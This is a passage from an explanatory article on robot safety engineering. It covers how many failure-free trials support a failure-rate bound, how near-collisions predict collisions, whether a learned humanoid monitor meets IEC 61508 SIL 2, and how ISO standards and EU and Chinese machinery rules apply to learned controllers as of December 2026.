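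Delay can also affect every component. If the controller, monitor and fallback share a computer that stalls for 0.2 seconds, none of them can respond, and a balance error in the same humanoid nearly doubles during the stall. A separate watchdog circuit can detect the missing messages, but it must trigger a response that works without the main computer, such as a mode in which the motors only resist movement.

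A fallback that worked in earlier tests can fail when the motors saturate, meaning they reach their torque limit. A 35-kilogram humanoid holding a 10-kilogram parcel puts about 220 newtons on each leg. If that force acts 10 centimetres from the knee, standing takes 22 newton-metres per knee. A fallback that makes the robot crouch might double that distance and so require 44 newton-metres. If the motor limit is 40 newton-metres, the robot can stand but collapses when it tries to crouch. Crouching without the parcel takes only 34 newton-metres, so a test with an unloaded robot would not reveal the problem.

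To find causes of failure that components share, testers can list the sensors, computers, power supplies and training simulators that each component depends on. They can then disturb every shared item during a run, for instance by freezing an encoder reading, delaying messages or limiting motor current.

Some protection can come from outside the robot. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* describes Agility humanoids working inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory, and safety systems that use sensors mounted around the workplace. A cage's protection does not depend on the robot's sensors or its estimate of a load, but the cage has to be strong enough to withstand a robot falling against it.

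### Four kinds of claim

Kim and colleagues distinguish formal guarantees, statistical evidence and empirical evidence. For robots with changing dynamics, it also helps to divide the statistical evidence into limits on the next run and limits on a long-run average.

| Claim | Example | What it assumes | How hardware can break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof for a model with bounded error | The robot always stops before contact if it can brake at 2 m/s² or more | The error stays within the bound; measurements and commands arrive correctly and on time | Oil on the floor, a heavier load, a motor at its limit |
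| Probability bound for similar future data | At most 5% of normal runs cause a false alarm | New runs resemble the calibration runs | A new gripper, or wear |
| Long-run average | Over time, about 5% of predictions fall outside the margin | The robot keeps running and the method keeps receiving correct feedback | A burst of errors during one fall, or a sensor that hides the errors |
| Test record | No falls in 300 runs with up to 8 kg on dry tile | Later use resembles the tests, and the system has not changed | An untested floor, or retrained software |

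A proof is the strongest of these claims, but engineers usually have to measure the bound it relies on. If the robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared or more in all of 300 independent test stops, they can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of similar stops would be weaker. The filter's proof is still correct, but the real robot's safety depends on this 1% figure. If the robot makes 100 hard stops a day, the data are compatible with an average of about one weaker stop a day.

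A useful safety claim states the event, the software version, the tested conditions and the number of runs, as in "Version 3 had no falls in 300 walks carrying 8 kilograms on dry tile." "The robot is safe carrying 8 kilograms" is less useful to a buyer because it specifies only the load.

### How many trials are enough?

If each trial has a probability p of failure, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which that chance is 5%:

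(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

No failures in 300 independent trials gives an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. One failure in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the testers then need about 470 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1%. If they fix the cause instead, they have a new system and must restart the count.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose testers do 30 trials on each of ten floors, and the floor alone decides whether the robot falls. They then have only ten independent results, and the upper bound is 26%.

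For a failure rate per hour, the same reasoning gives

failure-free hours needed ≈ 3 / (highest acceptable rate)

Supporting a bound of one dangerous failure per million hours requires about three million failure-free hours. That is 342 years for one robot running day and night, or about 3.4 years for 100 robots. Few companies would leave their software unchanged for that long. By comparison, 300 two-minute trials without a failure total ten hours and support a bound no tighter than 0.3 failures per hour.

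Targeted tests can provide more evidence in fewer hours. If an oily patch appears once per 1,000 hours, and the robot crosses one safely in all 300 independent trials, falls on oil should happen at most once per 100,000 hours. This bound holds only if the estimate of how often oil appears is correct. It also doesn't cover hazards that nobody chose to test.

Mint reports that makers of humanoid robots say they know of no one who has been seriously hurt or killed by one. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of hours the robots spent near people.

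### What near-collisions can predict

Near-collisions provide more data than collisions because they are more common. Suppose a robot has a near-collision every ten hours and a collision every 10,000 hours, on average. In 1,000 hours of testing, it will have about 100 near-collisions but a 90% chance of no collisions. If a software update cuts the near-collisions to 60 in the same number of hours, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Seeing an equally clear improvement in collisions would take about a million hours of testing with each version of the software.

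Predicting collisions requires one more number:

collision rate = near-collision rate × share of near-collisions that become collisions

Here the near-collision count includes events that end in contact. The share of near-collisions that end in contact has to stay the same between the tests and later use, but a dynamics shift can easily change it. In the earlier stopping example, the extra load leaves the number of near-collisions unchanged but raises the share that end in contact from none to all.

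Estimating collision rates from near-collisions also requires that both have the same causes. A robot whose motor suddenly cuts out, for example, may fall on someone without any earlier near-collisions. Successful interventions distort the share of near-collisions that become collisions, just as they distort checks of a risk forecast.

The recorded clearances can help estimate the collision rate. Suppose 1,000 hours contain 800 approaches closer than 50 centimetres, 200 closer than 40, 50 closer than 30, 12 closer than 20 and three closer than 10. The count falls to about a quarter with each 10-centimetre step, so continuing the pattern to zero clearance gives roughly 0.8 collisions per 1,000 hours. But the last step is based on only three events, and it assumes that braking works as well in the final 10 centimetres as before.

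The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires the European Commission to consider serious "close calls" when it decides which types of machine need stricter assessment.

### Does 99% accuracy satisfy Safety Integrity Level 2?

Sun and colleagues' monitor, PRISM, predicts whether a humanoid could stop safely. Based on simulated tests, they claim that a reliability above 99% "fundamentally satisfies the stringent risk-reduction requirements of SIL 2".

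Safety integrity levels (SILs) come from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. They apply to a complete safety function, from the sensors to the motors. If the function has to act no more than once a year, SIL 2 requires it to fail, on average, less than 1% of the times it is needed. If it has to act more often or continuously, SIL 2 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours.

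The hourly limit applies to Sun and colleagues' task, because the robot enters states from which it cannot stop safely whenever it picks something up or puts it down. PRISM's best result, 99.4% of unsafe states detected, appears to meet the first requirement but not this one. If the robot entered such states once a minute and the monitor missed 0.6% of the occasions, it would miss one about every three hours. This estimate is rough, because the published accuracy counts individual states and the monitor might catch a later state on the same occasion, but the result is still far from one failure per million hours.

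The once-a-year requirement could apply to a person pressing the emergency stop, but then the safety function would be the stop itself, which would have failed from more than a quarter of the simulated states. PRISM does not make the stop more reliable, because it does not yet act on its warnings. If it did, failures of the fallback would also add to the safety function's failure rate. With 99.4% detection and a fallback that failed in 5% of takeovers, the complete function would fail about 5.6% of the time.

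The 99% figure also depends on the threshold and the test conditions. Only the strictest of the six thresholds in the published table exceeded 99%, and the next one reached 98.4%. Detection was well below 99% on the recordings from the real robot and in the simulated test with higher friction. Sun and colleagues also report the best result as 99.73% in their text but 99.38% in their table.

IEC 61508 also has requirements that no accuracy figure can meet. Engineers have to calculate how often components such as sensors and processors fail dangerously, and how many of those failures the system detects. Some designs also need a second channel that keeps working if the first fails. Developers have to follow a controlled process for specifying, designing, checking and changing the software, because design mistakes don't occur at random the way failures from worn-out parts do.

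Sun and colleagues' results therefore do not show that PRISM meets SIL 2. They are a test record from one simulated task.

### Standards and law in December 2026

The main safety standard for robot arms in factories is ISO 10218. ISO (2025) published the current edition of Part 1 in February 2025. Part 1 covers safe design, risk reduction and the information that manufacturers must give users. It treats the robot as an incomplete machine, so a certificate for the arm alone does not cover the gripper, the load or the workplace. It also excludes robots that the public can reach.

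A manufacturer can use a learned controller in a robot arm and add separate safety functions, such as speed limits and protective stops. A learned monitor that performs one of those functions must be much more reliable than the controller. For example, Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that its arm, which works without a fence, had been certified to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of control systems. The company says all of the arm's safety functions reached Performance Level d, which corresponds to fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours.

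Existing standards do not fully cover walking robots. BSI, the British standards body, notes that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that must balance actively, and that the standard for service robots does not cover industrial sites. ISO 25785-1 should cover walking robots, but it is still a draft. ISO's project page listed it at the committee consultation stage in June 2026. ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it and aim to publish it in about May 2028. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel project to adopt it as a European standard.

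No manufacturer can therefore claim that its learned controller or monitor conforms to a finished ISO 25785-1. The draft standard covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. A remote-controlled humanoid performing for a crowd would be outside its scope on both counts. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and also found that safety standards were adapting more slowly than the technology.

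The EU's Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, without a transition period, according to Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026). Until then, the Machinery Directive remains in force. The new regulation explicitly counts software as a possible safety component. It also requires an outside body to assess several high-risk categories. According to a European Parliament summary, these include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. Gowling WLG adds that machines with such systems built in are another category, and that their behaviour must stay within defined limits however it evolves.

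A learned monitor that stops a robot to protect people is a clear candidate for this assessment. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a network that engineers train and then freeze before sale. Intertek (2025), a company that sells testing, argues that it does, because the risk comes from how machine learning produces behaviour and not only from continued learning. Planning for this interpretation is cautious, but the wording could also support a narrower one.

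A learned walking controller is harder to classify. The regulation's definition of a safety component mainly covers parts that a machine could work without, and a humanoid cannot work without its walking controller. However, the fallback that keeps the robot upright during an emergency stop arguably performs a safety function. If one network handles both walking and stopping, the whole network might need an outside assessment. Keeping the fallback separate could therefore simplify certification as well as reduce common-cause failures.

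In July 2026, a second law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved machinery out of the part of the AI Act whose high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. In the meantime, a high-risk system that meets the recognised AI Act standards counts as meeting the Machinery Regulation's safety requirements. The new law also explains that an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks. A monitor intended to prevent collisions qualifies, unlike a controller intended solely for automation.

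Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises this two-year gap and warns that a narrower definition of safety components could exclude AI-supported braking. The concern about the gap is reasonable, because detailed duties on matters such as data and quality management will not apply directly to machinery during it. But the article goes too far in suggesting that the Machinery Regulation has no comparable rules, since the regulation will require outside assessment of some learned safety functions from January 2027.

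Deployers also have to check whether later changes count as a "substantial modification" under the Machinery Regulation. The ​definition includes digital changes that the manufacturer did not plan, if they create or increase a risk and make certain new protective measures necessary. Retraining a controller for heavier parcels could meet that definition. At trade fairs and demonstrations, exhibitors may show a robot that does not yet comply if they put up a visible sign, but they must still protect the people present.

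China has published numerical targets early. Beijing Daily reports that China's first six national standards for humanoid robots take effect on 1 April 2027. They set a target success rate of at least 90% when one arm grasps rigid objects and 85% for fragile ones. These targets still allow many failed grasps and are not safety limits. The recommended top speed near people, 0.5 metres per second, is more useful for safety. At that speed, the load in the stopping example adds only about 2 centimetres to the stopping distance, so an error in the estimated load matters much less.
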